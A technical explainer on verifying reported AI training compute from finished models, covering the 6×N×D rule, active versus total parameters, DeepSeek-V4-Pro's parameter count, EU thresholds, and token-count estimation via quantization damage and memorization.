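# Checking reported training compute against model weights, capabilities and scaling laws

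## What does a training compute claim say, and what in the finished model could contradict it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers state it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Totals for large language models now range from about 10²⁴ to about 10²⁶ FLOP. The figure is a total, not a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week at that rate. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take one such chip about 53,000 weeks, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips.

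The EU's AI Act puts extra requirements on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Kumar and Manning, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025). A developer whose true figure is slightly above such a threshold has an incentive to report one slightly below it, so others have reason to question the report.

The obvious evidence for a compute claim would be the developer's records of how many chips ran, for how long and at what utilization. Outsiders rarely see these records. Laboratories mostly keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 noted in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But outsiders can often get the finished model, or at least some access to it. A model-based check tests a compute claim using only the finished model.

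### Parameters, tokens and stages of training

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed pattern of calculations, called its architecture. It processes text as tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge corpus, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more probable.

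Other stages follow pretraining. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), the technical report on a family of six open language models, documents them in unusual detail. The largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. It then went through about 1.9 trillion tokens of "mid-training", which has the same objective but uses longer, more carefully chosen documents. Next came reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a verifier scores the outcome, and training favors the behavior that succeeded. Finally, the model was trained on 330 billion tokens of demonstrations.

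The usual measure of how well pretraining went is held-out loss, the average error in predicting text that the model did not train on. For a text of T tokens it is

L = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 13.5% on (geometric) average. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this loss falls smoothly and predictably as parameters, data and compute grow, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Without that regularity, a model's loss would carry little information about the compute behind it.

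### Six operations per parameter per token

Most of the computation in a language model is multiplying vectors by matrices of parameters. When a token passes forward through a layer, each parameter adds one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter per token.

Learning requires a backward pass as well, and *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, has a clear derivation of its cost. The computer has to work out how the loss would change with the layer's input, so that it can carry the error back to earlier layers. It also has to work out how the loss would change with each parameter, so that it can update them. Each calculation is a matrix product of the same size as the forward one and costs another 2 operations per parameter. The sum is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, and for a whole training run

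C ≈ 6 × N × D,

with C the training compute, N the parameters in use for each token and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used this rule in 2020, and the paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has a compute table built the same way.

Apertus 70B, an open Swiss model, is a simple example because it uses every parameter for every token. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The rule gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The paper's more detailed count is 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 7% more.

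A gap of that size is normal. The rule leaves out the compute used for attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to earlier ones, and this compute grows with the length of text the model reads at once. For Meta's Llama 2 models, a full operation count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) is 12% above the rule's estimate at 7 billion parameters and 20% above it at 70 billion. Kaplan and colleagues considered the omission minor as long as the model's width (the length of the vector that represents each token) exceeds a twelfth of the context length. The largest K2-Horizon model has a width of 6,144 and pretrained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so it easily met that condition. Its last two mid-training stages used sequences of 524,288 tokens and fell far short of the condition, so the rule probably gives a large undercount for those 0.3 trillion tokens.

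### Total and active parameters

For many recent models, N counts only the active parameters, meaning those used for any one token, rather than all the parameters in the file. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Most layers of the largest K2-Horizon model have 192 such experts, of which 8 process any given token, plus one that processes every token. The model has 379.2 billion parameters in total, of which 23.6 billion are active.

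Training compute scales with the number of active parameters. With 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens, the rule gives 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using total parameters by mistake would give 3.4 × 10²⁵, which is sixteen times too high and above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

"Active" also has more than one definition. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives exact counts for a model of 31.75 billion parameters, of which 3.31 billion are active without the input embedding (the table that turns tokens into vectors) and 3.75 billion with it, a difference of 13%. The smaller number is better for estimating compute, since looking up a row in a table takes no multiplication. K2-Horizon's count of 23.6 billion leaves out both the input embedding and the output matrix, but using the output matrix does take multiplication. Adding that matrix's 1.5 billion parameters raises the compute estimate by 6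 or 7%.

Less commonly, the file understates the computation. Some models send each token through the same layers several times, so *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) counts a repeated layer once for every pass.

### What a reported figure covers

Two people can honestly report different training compute totals for the same model if they count different stages of training. Pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model took 2.14 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the same rule, mid-training and training on the final demonstrations add about 0.32 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 15% of the pretraining figure, not including any RL.

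RL compute has to be counted separately. For each generated token, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two operations per parameter for the forward pass that generates it, two for a reference model's forward pass to evaluate it, and the usual six for updating the model. The total is 10 operations per parameter if both models are the same size. The finished model contains no record of how many tokens it generated during RL.

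The formula 6 × N × D leaves out compute that contributes no training step to the final model. The K2 Team rolled its largest pretraining run back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times after the loss jumped or other problems appeared, and the deepest rollback alone discarded 4,217 steps, about 1% of the run. Roughly 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens across the model family were synthetic, and generating them with other models also took compute.

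Definitions of training compute differ on whether to count stages other than pretraining. Heim and Koessler recommended measuring pretraining alone because later stages usually took about 1% as much compute, and at most 14% in the ordinary cases they knew of. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. The practical case for measuring only pretraining has since weakened. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its law, but developers now rely heavily on distillation (training a model on another's outputs), synthetic data and RL.

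Compute claims can also differ because they count operations differently. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) lists 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, where the rule gives 7.2 × 10²³. Several other entries in the same table are also about half of what the rule gives, as one would expect if a multiplication followed by an addition counted as one operation. The research group Epoch AI, whose *Estimation* page documents the methods behind its database of models, counts that pair as two. If a claim differs from the rule by exactly a factor of two, the units should therefore be checked before anyone suspects a false report.

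A claim may also give no parameter count, no token count and no compute figure for any particular model. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish later clarified that this includes RL. A commenter there pointed out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Showing that one Claude model used more than 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore not refute the claim.

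### How a check works

A more specific claim gives four quantities to compare with the actual model: size, tokens, loss and capability. Given the rule, a compute figure and a parameter count determine the number of tokens. Parameters and tokens together imply, through a scaling law, roughly what held-out loss the model should reach. Models trained with similar compute and similar methods also tend to have similar capabilities.

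Suppose the Apertus developers had claimed 10²⁴ FLOP for their 70-billion-parameter model. The weights are public, so anyone can confirm the size. The claim would then imply 10²⁴ / (6 × 70 × 10⁹), or about 2.4 trillion training tokens. Suppose also that a test of the finished model indicated 15 trillion tokens, give or take a factor of 2. Training would then have taken between 3.2 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the claim would be inconsistent with the model.

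The actual figure of 6.74 × 10²⁴ falls inside that range, so it would pass the same check. Passing does not confirm the figure, because a claim of 1.2 × 10²⁵ would also have passed. The strength of the evidence from a pass depends on which false claims the check would have caught.

Some checks would catch almost no false claims, so passing them is uninformative, even when the claimed figure lies comfortably within the accepted range. Capability comparisons often have this problem. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) presents a model that activates at most 16 billion parameters per token and performs on par with DeepSeek's earlier V4-Pro base model, which activates 49 billion. The developers attribute much of the gain to better training data. An outsider who saw only the matching scores might well assign the two models similar compute, and could not tell from the scores that their active parameter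 counts differ threefold.

### Bounds, estimates and errors that multiply

An estimate of training compute may be too high or too low, while a lower bound cannot exceed the true total. The two are easy to confuse on a chart. *Limite 1B* (2026), the report on a small language model, describes its own 6 × N × D figures as "an estimate, not a measured total". For the competitor MiniCPM5 2B, its chart includes only the trillion tokens of mid-training and leaves out the earlier pretraining. The true total must be higher, so that figure is a lower bound. The Qwen3.5 figure assumes the 36 trillion tokens that the developer reported for the previous generation, Qwen3. It is an estimate because the actual number of tokens could be higher or lower.

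A lower bound above the claimed figure is enough to show that a developer understated its compute, however much other compute went unrecorded. An estimate above the claimed figure proves little until someone has worked out its error. Overstatement is harder to test when the claim counts all compute, because abandoned branches and discarded synthetic data could account for almost any excess over what the check finds.

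Because the rule is a product, errors in its ingredients multiply, and researchers state them as factors. "A factor of 3" means anything from a third of the estimate to three times it. (Plus-or-minus notation breaks down at this size: 10²⁴ plus or minus 2 × 10²⁴ would include negative compute.) If an outsider knows the active parameters to within a factor of 2 and the tokens to within a factor of 3, the product could be off by a factor of 6 at worst. If the two errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, they partly cancel, and the combined factor is

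exp(√((ln 2)² + (ln 3)²)) ≈ 3.7.

The larger error dominates. Knowing the parameters exactly would only bring 3.7 down to 3.

Epoch AI grades the training compute estimates in its database by how uncertain they are. "Confident" means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. The GPT-4 estimate is graded "speculative" because it relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time.

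Even when a developer publishes every input to the rule, the estimate can be too imprecise to settle a close case. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the generation before V4.1, gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion pretraining tokens for V4-Pro. The rule yields 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3% short of 10²⁵. That gap is smaller than the rule's 12 to 20% error for the Llama 2 models, and the estimate leaves out the RL and distillation that V4-Pro went through after pretraining.

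### What an outsider may hold

How far a check can go depends on the access.

| What the outsider holds | Checks it permits | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Exact count of total parameters; active parameters from the architecture; loss on any text; any benchmark | Token count, except by inference; compute spent on RL and abandoned runs |
| An API (paid remote access) that returns token probabilities | Loss on chosen text; benchmarks; indirect inference of size | A direct parameter count |
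| An API that returns text only | Benchmarks; questions about obscure facts, as an indirect sign of size | Direct measurement of loss; a direct parameter count |
| Published scores | Comparison with models of known compute | Any new measurement |

Downloaded weights are by far the best of these, and DeepSeek, the Apertus developers and the K2 Team have released theirs. The K2 Team also published its data, training logs and intermediate checkpoints, so an outsider can follow the training run itself and needs a model-based check much less.

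Loss is also hard to compare with a scaling law's prediction because scaling laws describe a model at the end of pretraining, and later training stages change the probabilities it assigns to ordinary text. An API usually serves only the later version. The developer of an open model may release both versions, as the Apertus team did, which makes the comparison much cleaner.

Closed developers have recently begun to publish some of this evidence. 机器之心, a Chinese publication on AI, reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that OpenAI released its pretraining-loss curve on November 22, 2026, covering models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and one unreleased model, and that Anthropic followed about two weeks later with a curve going back to the first Claude. Laboratories had long treated these curves as some of their most sensitive secrets. Outsiders can now compare a published loss with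 a compute claim, but both numbers come from the same developer, and outsiders can't repeat the loss measurement without access to the pretrained model.

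## What do published weights show about size and compute per token?

Anyone can count the parameters of an open model without trusting its developer or downloading most of the model. Open models usually come as safetensors files. Each file starts with a header that lists the name, number type and shape of every tensor in it (a tensor is a block of numbers, such as a matrix). *Metadata Parsing*, a guide from the model-hosting site Hugging Face, explains how to fetch only the header. One request fetches the file's first eight bytes, which give the header's length, and a second fetches the header itself. Multiplying the dimensions of each tensor and adding the results gives the total number of parameters.

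That total can include numbers that training never adjusted. The guide's sample output for the smallest GPT-2 model is 137,022,720, but the model has about 124.4 million parameters. The difference is exactly the size of the 12 fixed masks stored in the file, one 1,024 × 1,024 mask per layer, that keep tokens from attending to later ones. Counting parameters therefore requires checking the tensors' names as well as their shapes.

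Counting active parameters also requires the configuration file, a short text file of settings for running the model, including how many experts process each token.

### Counting DeepSeek-V4-Pro

A matrix that turns a vector of N numbers into one of M numbers has N × M parameters, and adding up these products for all of a model's matrices gives most of its parameter count.

According to a copy of its configuration on Hugging Face, V4-Pro has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. The feed-forward part contains 384 routed experts, of which 6 process any given token, and one shared expert that processes every token. Each expert has three matrices that map between the model's width and an inner width of 3,072, so it has 3 × 7,168 × 3,072 ≈ 66.1 million parameters.

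Attention parameters are harder to count because V4-Pro splits its large matrices into smaller factors. To form queries (each token's vectors for searching earlier text), a layer shrinks 7,168 numbers to 1,536, then expands them to 128 heads of 512 numbers each. The two matrices for these steps have 11.0 million and 100.7 million parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a similar two-step projection for the output, whose matrices have 67.1 million and 117.4 million parameters. Keys and values add 3.7 million, bringing the total to about 300 million per layer. The matrices that compress earlier text add another 7 or 31 million, depending on the type of layer.

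| Part of V4-Pro | Total parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 1,547.4 | 24.2 |
| Shared experts | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Attention | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Routers and connections between layers | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Input embedding | 0.9 | 0 |
| Output matrix | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 1,573.0 | 48.9 |

V4-Pro also has an auxiliary layer that learns to predict one token further ahead. It has its own 385 experts and, according to NVIDIA's guide to *DeepSeek-V4*, two extra projection matrices. The layer adds 25.8 billion parameters, bringing the total to 1,598.8 billion. Canada Quant, a group that converted the model to another number format, gives a total of 1,598.84 billion in *DeepSeek-V4-Pro · NVFP4-FP8 · MTP* (2026). The total and the table's active count match DeepSeek's rounded figures of 1.6 trillion and 49 billion. Canada Quant's active count of 49.60 billion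 is 1.5% above the table's.

File sizes provide a second check, but only if the number format is known. Most files in DeepSeek's own listing are 13.9 GB, about what one layer should take up. A layer's 25.4 billion routed-expert parameters take up 12.7 GB at 4 bits each, their scale factors (one byte for every 32 parameters) take up 0.8 GB, and everything else takes up about 0.4 GB. Assuming the common 16 bits per parameter would give about 7 billion parameters per layer instead of nearly 26 billion.

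The header can also give a misleading parameter count. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a reference page on the model, lists 8-bit integers among the tensor types even though the experts are 4-bit, probably because each byte holds two parameters. If so, the shapes in the headers add up to only about 812 billion, before scale factors, and anyone counting parameters has to double the count for the expert tensors to get the correct total.

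### From parameters to compute

With 48.9 billion active parameters, V4-Pro needs about 98 billion operations per token for a forward pass and 293 billion for a training step. Over the reported 33 trillion tokens, that comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's rounded parameter count gives the same total.

DeepSeek's model card for *DeepSeek-V4* gives no training compute figure to compare with this estimate. The nearest substitute comes from another AI company, Magic, which says in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched V4-Pro's base model with about 50 times less compute, or around half of what GPT-3 took. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so this implies roughly 8 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro, which matches the estimate here as closely as two rounded multipliers allow. But Magic used the same 6 × N × D rule, so the agreement only shows that both calculations started from the same inputs.

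### Where the rule errs

The rule leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens because they use no parameters. By Epoch AI's formula, each earlier position takes 2 × H × (D + N) operations per layer. In this formula, H is the number of heads, D is the size of a head's key and N is the size of its output. For V4-Pro, that is 2 × 128 × (512 + 512) = 262,144 operations. If every token attended to all earlier ones in a sequence of 4,096 tokens, attention would add about a third to the compute for the forward pass.

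V4-Pro avoids most of this computation. As Sebastian Raschka explains, it pools groups of older tokens into fewer entries, so each layer has less to search. One type of layer pools every 4 tokens and reads at most 1,024 of the resulting entries. The other pools every 128 tokens and reads all the entries. Both also read the last 128 tokens unpooled. With these settings, the operations that the rule misses add about 6% to its estimate for the forward pass in sequences of 4,096 tokens, 17% at 65,536 and 110% at a million.

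The training sequence length started at 4,096 tokens and ended at a million. *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't give the number of tokens trained at each length, so the average error is uncertain. Tokens also could not attend to other documents packed into the same sequence, which reduces the necessary computation when documents are short.

The auxiliary prediction layer also adds 3.7% to training compute. Each token passes through 0.9 billion active parameters in that layer and then through the output matrix a second time, and the usual active count omits both. Muon, the algorithm that updates most of V4-Pro's parameters, adds about 1% more because it performs matrix multiplications on every expert after each batch, regardless of which tokens used that expert.

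These corrections are small, but they matter for V4-Pro, which the plain rule puts only 3% below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding the prediction layer, Muon and attention at 4,096 tokens gives about 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and using 65,536 tokens throughout gives about 1.17 × 10²⁵. Without attention, the total is 1.01 × 10²⁵, though rounding in "33 trillion" could account for the 1% excess. Pretraining compute was therefore probably slightly above the threshold, based on DeepSeek's own inputs.

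The corrections depend on the model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 93 layers, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) found from the model's released configuration that 69 of them use linear attention. The compute that linear attention uses per token does not grow with the length of the text, so only the other 24 layers need the correction for text length.

Embeddings matter mainly in small models. The input embedding and output matrix together make up 18% of all parameters in the smallest *K2-Horizon* model and under 1% in the largest. Counting V4-Pro's input embedding as active would make the estimate 2% too high.

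*Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 104 billion active parameters and built-in vision. Its image encoder processes only images, so a compute estimate would be too high if it counted the encoder's parameters as active for every text token, and too low if it left the encoder out. The estimate also depends on how the developer trained the encoder. According to Diogenes's notes on the report, also titled *Kimi K3*, Moonshot trained it from scratch. A developer who instead attached an already trained encoder and froze it would use no compute to update its parameters, but someone would already have used compute to train it.

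The number format can change how a developer reports a model's operations, but not how many the model performs. Epoch AI counts a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. *DeepSeek-V4* instead reports the compute needed to run its models in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", which converts operations to an 8-bit standard. At a million tokens of context, about 60% of the attention operations estimated above belong to a 4-bit search step. If each of those counted as half an operation, the reported attention compute would fall by 30%, even though the model performed the same number of operations. A training figure in converted units would need to be converted back before it could be compared with an operation count.

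### When true compute is lower than the count suggests

Developers can easily add total parameters without adding much compute. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model with 688 billion parameters, says that its developers raised the number of routed experts from 192 in the previous version to 256 while keeping 33 billion parameters active. SemiAnalysis reports that the listed size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro rose from 1.6 to 1.7 trillion parameters with the August 2026 release, in which DeepSeek attached a module that drafts tokens to speed up answers. Estimating compute from active parameters avoids most of the error that such additions would cause.

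Padding the active parameters would be more deceptive. Suppose a developer trained a model with 30 layers and then added 31 that pass their input through unchanged. The active count would roughly double, and so would the estimate from the rule, while the true training compute stayed the same. An inspector could find such layers by removing them and seeing no change in the loss. If the developer had trained them briefly, removing them might raise the loss, which would make the test less clear. A developer might pad a model to look like a larger laboratory, but would have no reason to do so if it wanted to stay below a legal threshold.

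The same error can occur without any misreporting if the model grew during training. The early tokens passed through fewer parameters than the final model contains, so multiplying the total number of tokens by the final parameter count overestimates training compute.

### When true compute is higher

Pruning has the opposite effect, so estimates based on the final model's size are too low. A developer trains a large model, removes the less useful parameters and trains the remainder a little more to recover lost performance. Suppose the large model had 98 billion active parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens, and the pruned one had 49 billion and trained on another trillion. The true total is 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An outsider who knew about all 11 trillion tokens but saw only the final size would calculate 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the true total. If the developer reported only the last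 trillion tokens, the estimate would be 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/21 of the true total.

Reusing another model's weights also hides compute. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter Korean model whose developers started it from selected weights of its predecessor and enlarged the pool of experts from 128 to 320. A count based on the new model's own training tokens would leave out the compute used to train the predecessor. Epoch AI adds the compute of pretrained models used as components, but a developer may define its figure differently. An outsider who has both models' files can at least look for signs that they are related. The two Solar models share a width of 4,096, 48 layers and the same tokenizer. Unrelated models can also share dimensions, so comparing the weights themselves would give stronger evidence. DeepSeek's model card lists V4's dependencies as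 "N/A", which an outsider cannot confirm from the parameter count.

Even the number of active experts depends on a setting that anyone can edit. FriendliAI's *Why top-k = 4 is reasonable* describes a version of V4-Pro that has the same weights and tensor shapes but uses 4 routed experts per token instead of 6. That version's configuration file implies 40.8 billion active parameters, so the original training took 20% more compute per token than an outsider would calculate from it.

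After pretraining V4-Pro, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for domains such as mathematics and coding, each with its own RL, and then trained a single final model to imitate them. Training the specialists used compute without adding parameters to the final model. When the loss suddenly jumped, DeepSeek rolled training back a short way and temporarily ran an extra forward pass over each batch to choose experts in advance. Training took about 20% longer while this mode was on.

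Many developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass, which adds operations. Recomputing everything would raise the total from 6 operations per parameter per token to 8, so a claim based on the chips' activity could be a third higher than the rule's estimate even if both were accurate. V4's training software recomputes only selected parts.

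The largest unknown is the number of training tokens, which neither the headers nor the configuration records. Training V4-Pro on 3.3 trillion tokens would have produced the same tensor shapes with a tenth of the compute.

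## Can the number of training tokens be estimated from a finished model?

No published work appears to have tested a method for estimating total pretraining tokens from a finished model. Some properties of a model change as it trains on more text, including how well it tolerates rounding of its weights, how much training data it has memorized and some statistics of its weight matrices. In principle, an outsider could measure one of these and work backward to a token count, but researchers have studied them mostly for other reasons.

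Methods that use a record of the training run avoid the problem. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that attach a running count of operations and data to their outputs. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes an effort to release a model's data, recipe and compute graph so that outsiders can audit the run.

### Which tokens to count

In the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, D is the number of tokens the model processed, so text used twice in training counts twice. Epoch AI's version of the rule makes this explicit by multiplying the number of training examples by the number of epochs, or passes through the dataset.

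A model's dataset can be much smaller than the number of tokens it trained on, because training can repeat data. The models in Pythia, an open suite, each trained on 300 billion tokens, but one pass through the data takes only about 206 billion. An outsider who used the dataset size as the number of training tokens would underestimate training compute by almost a third.

Published token counts don't always include repeated data. *OLMoTrace* (2025), which describes a tool for tracing a model's outputs to its training data, lists 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining text and 34 billion of mid-training text for the open model OLMo-2-32B. The mid-training figure leaves out sources that already appeared in pretraining. That makes sense for tracing outputs, but training on those sources again took as much compute per token as the first time.

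Continued pretraining, which means training an existing model on more text, hides compute in the same way as Solar Open 2's reused weights if only the new text is counted. For one competitor, VibeThinker 3B, the compute chart in *Limite 1B* covers only a stage of training on code.

Synthetic text makes it hard to estimate how much distinct text a model was trained on. If a developer has a model rewrite one article in ten ways, training on all ten versions takes about ten times as much compute as training on the original, though the content is mostly the same.

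The number of bytes per token also depends on the tokenizer and the language. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compares three tokenizers, all of which encode English web text at 4.4 to 4.7 bytes per token. For Thai, Qwen3.8's tokenizer averages 10.3 bytes per token and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash's averages 2.9, so the same Thai text gives MiniMax's model 3.6 times as many tokens. Estimating a model's training tokens from an amount of text therefore requires that model's own tokenizer.

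### Damage from rounding the weights

Developers often train models with 16 bits per parameter, and users then round the parameters to 4 bits or fewer to save memory. This rounding, called quantization, increases the model's loss, and the increase tends to be larger for models trained on more tokens.

Ouyang and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*. They took 20 checkpoints from each of six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and used a standard method called GPTQ to round each checkpoint to 2, 3 and 4 bits. They then compared the loss on 1,000 web texts before and after rounding. Their fitted law for the increase is

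ΔL = 0.017 × D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 × P^5.4967),

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters outside the embeddings and P the number of bits. Their explanation is that weights change a lot between early checkpoints, so the model has to be robust to small changes. Late in training the weights barely move, and rounding pushes them outside the narrow range in which they have recently varied.

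Ouyang and colleagues suggested using this damage as a sign of how fully trained a model is. An outsider who knows N can also solve for the number of tokens:

D = (ΔL × N^0.2261 × P^5.4967 / 0.017)^1.904.

For example, the law predicts that rounding Apertus 70B to 4 bits would raise its loss by 0.24 if it was trained on the reported 15 trillion tokens, but by only 0.09 if it was trained on the 2.4 trillion implied by the imaginary false claim of 10²⁴ FLOP. The two token counts would be easy to tell apart if the law held for Apertus.

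The exponent of 1.904 magnifies errors, so if the measured damage is 20% too high, the token estimate is 41% too high. The fit is also uncertain. The formula implies that a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 10 trillion tokens before 4-bit rounding raises its loss by 0.2, but a table in the same paper gives 17 trillion. The table's 4-bit entries imply an exponent on D of about 0.65, so they probably come from a separate fit. Both token counts are extrapolations, at least 50 times the number that any checkpoint in the experiment was trained on.

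Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained their own models, with 30 to 220 million parameters and 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. They fitted

ΔL = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c),

which explained 97% of the variance in the damage. They found a and b to be similar, so damage depends mainly on the number of tokens per parameter. That conflicts with the Pythia law. If N and D both grow tenfold, damage roughly doubles under the Pythia law and barely changes under this one. An outsider who calibrated the method on small models would therefore get quite different token counts for a large model depending on which law they chose. Kumar and colleagues themselves put more weight on the trend than on their constants, because small differences in implementation can change such constants drastically.

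A more basic objection is that the damage may mostly reflect the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it toward the end of training. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) tracked the damage through the training of open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage rose early, stayed fairly constant over trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant, and jumped when the learning rate fell.

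They also ran a controlled test with a model of 160 million parameters, lowering the learning rate after various numbers of tokens between 12 and 100 billion. All the runs ended with comparable damage. An outsider who used a fitted law to estimate the token count from the damage would get nearly the same number for the shortest and longest runs, so at least one estimate would be wrong by a factor of about 2.9 or more.

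Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues reproduced the earlier result, in which damage grows with tokens, using a schedule that lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training. With a schedule that holds the rate constant and then drops it, damage grew more slowly at 70 million parameters and did not grow at 160 million. Higher peak learning rates also gave less damage, even between models with similar loss.

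I'd be wrong to read this as showing that tokens have no effect.

 

*Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) found, in experiments with up to 200 billion tokens, that error also grows with the number of tokens when developers apply 4-bit rounding during training. But an outsider would need to know the learning-rate schedule, or have reference models trained with the same schedule, to separate its effect on error from that of the token count.

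Later training stages complicate the measurement further. In SmolLM3, training on longer texts reduced the damage, mid-training increased it, and the final fine-tuning stages reduced it again. The released model is a weighted average of two checkpoints and is damaged less than either. The rounding method also affects the damage. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 76 quantized configurations and found that models rounded to the same number of bits ranged from nearly intact to severely degraded, depending on model size, method and task. A 4-bit test would reveal little about DeepSeek's V4-Pro because the experts in the released files are already at 4 bits.

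### Memorization and tests for known texts

A model can memorize only a limited amount of text, so the more text it trains on, the smaller the share it can memorize. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) measured this limit by training small models on random token sequences. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. The number of bits memorized is the information in the dataset minus the bits needed to encode it using the model.

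The models memorized small datasets completely, so the total they memorized grew with the dataset until it leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, Apertus 70B could memorize about 250 billion bits, or 0.017 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. The total would be the same after 2.4 trillion tokens, so once a model reaches its limit, the amount it has memorized is better evidence of its size than of how many tokens it trained on.

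Membership tests look at individual texts instead. The simplest version guesses that a text was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below some cutoff. Morris and colleagues scored such guesses with F1, a measure that combines how many of the flagged texts really were in the training data with how many of the training texts the test flagged. Here 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They fitted the curve

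F1 = ½ × (1 + 1.34 × σ(−0.034 × (x − 33.14))),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and x is proportional to the number of training examples divided by the model's capacity. (The paper prints this ratio upside down, which would make the score rise with more data.)

To check the curve, they trained models of 124 million and 1.56 billion parameters on datasets for which it predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. The larger model scored 0.546, 0.711 and 0.959, and the smaller one 0.534, 0.657 and 0.980. In all six cases, the dataset size calculated from the score using the curve is within about a factor of 2 of the true size.

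That accuracy would be useful, but the method works only for very short training runs. If the examples were 64 tokens long, as in the paper's other text experiments, the six runs used about 0.8 to 7 tokens per parameter. Apertus 70B was trained on 214 tokens per parameter, and Morris and colleagues' curve predicts chance-level results for models trained on 100 or more.

A chance-level result could still rule out a very low token count. V4-Pro's reported 33 trillion tokens come to 21 per parameter, counting all its parameters, and the curve predicts a score of 0.50. If DeepSeek had trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens, the predicted score would be about 0.84. A score of 0.50 would therefore be evidence against a claim of 3.3 trillion tokens, provided that the curve holds for a mixture-of-experts model a thousand times larger than those in the experiment.

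The test also requires texts known to have been in the training data, and similar texts known not to have been. Outsiders rarely have either when the data is undisclosed. If the supposed training texts were never in the dataset, the score would be at chance for any token count. Repetition causes the opposite error. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that models reproduce more of a text the more often it appears in the training data. An outsider who tested only popular texts could therefore mistake a large dataset for a small one.

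### Statistics of the weights

Another approach is to look for traces of training length in the weights. For a weight matrix W, the eigenvalues of WᵀW show how strongly W stretches vectors in different directions. In a random matrix they stay within a limited range, but training tends to produce a long tail of large eigenvalues, whose density falls roughly as λ^(−α). Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed a theory from this observation in which an α between 2 and 4 indicates a well-trained layer and an α above 4 an undertrained one, as *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) explains.

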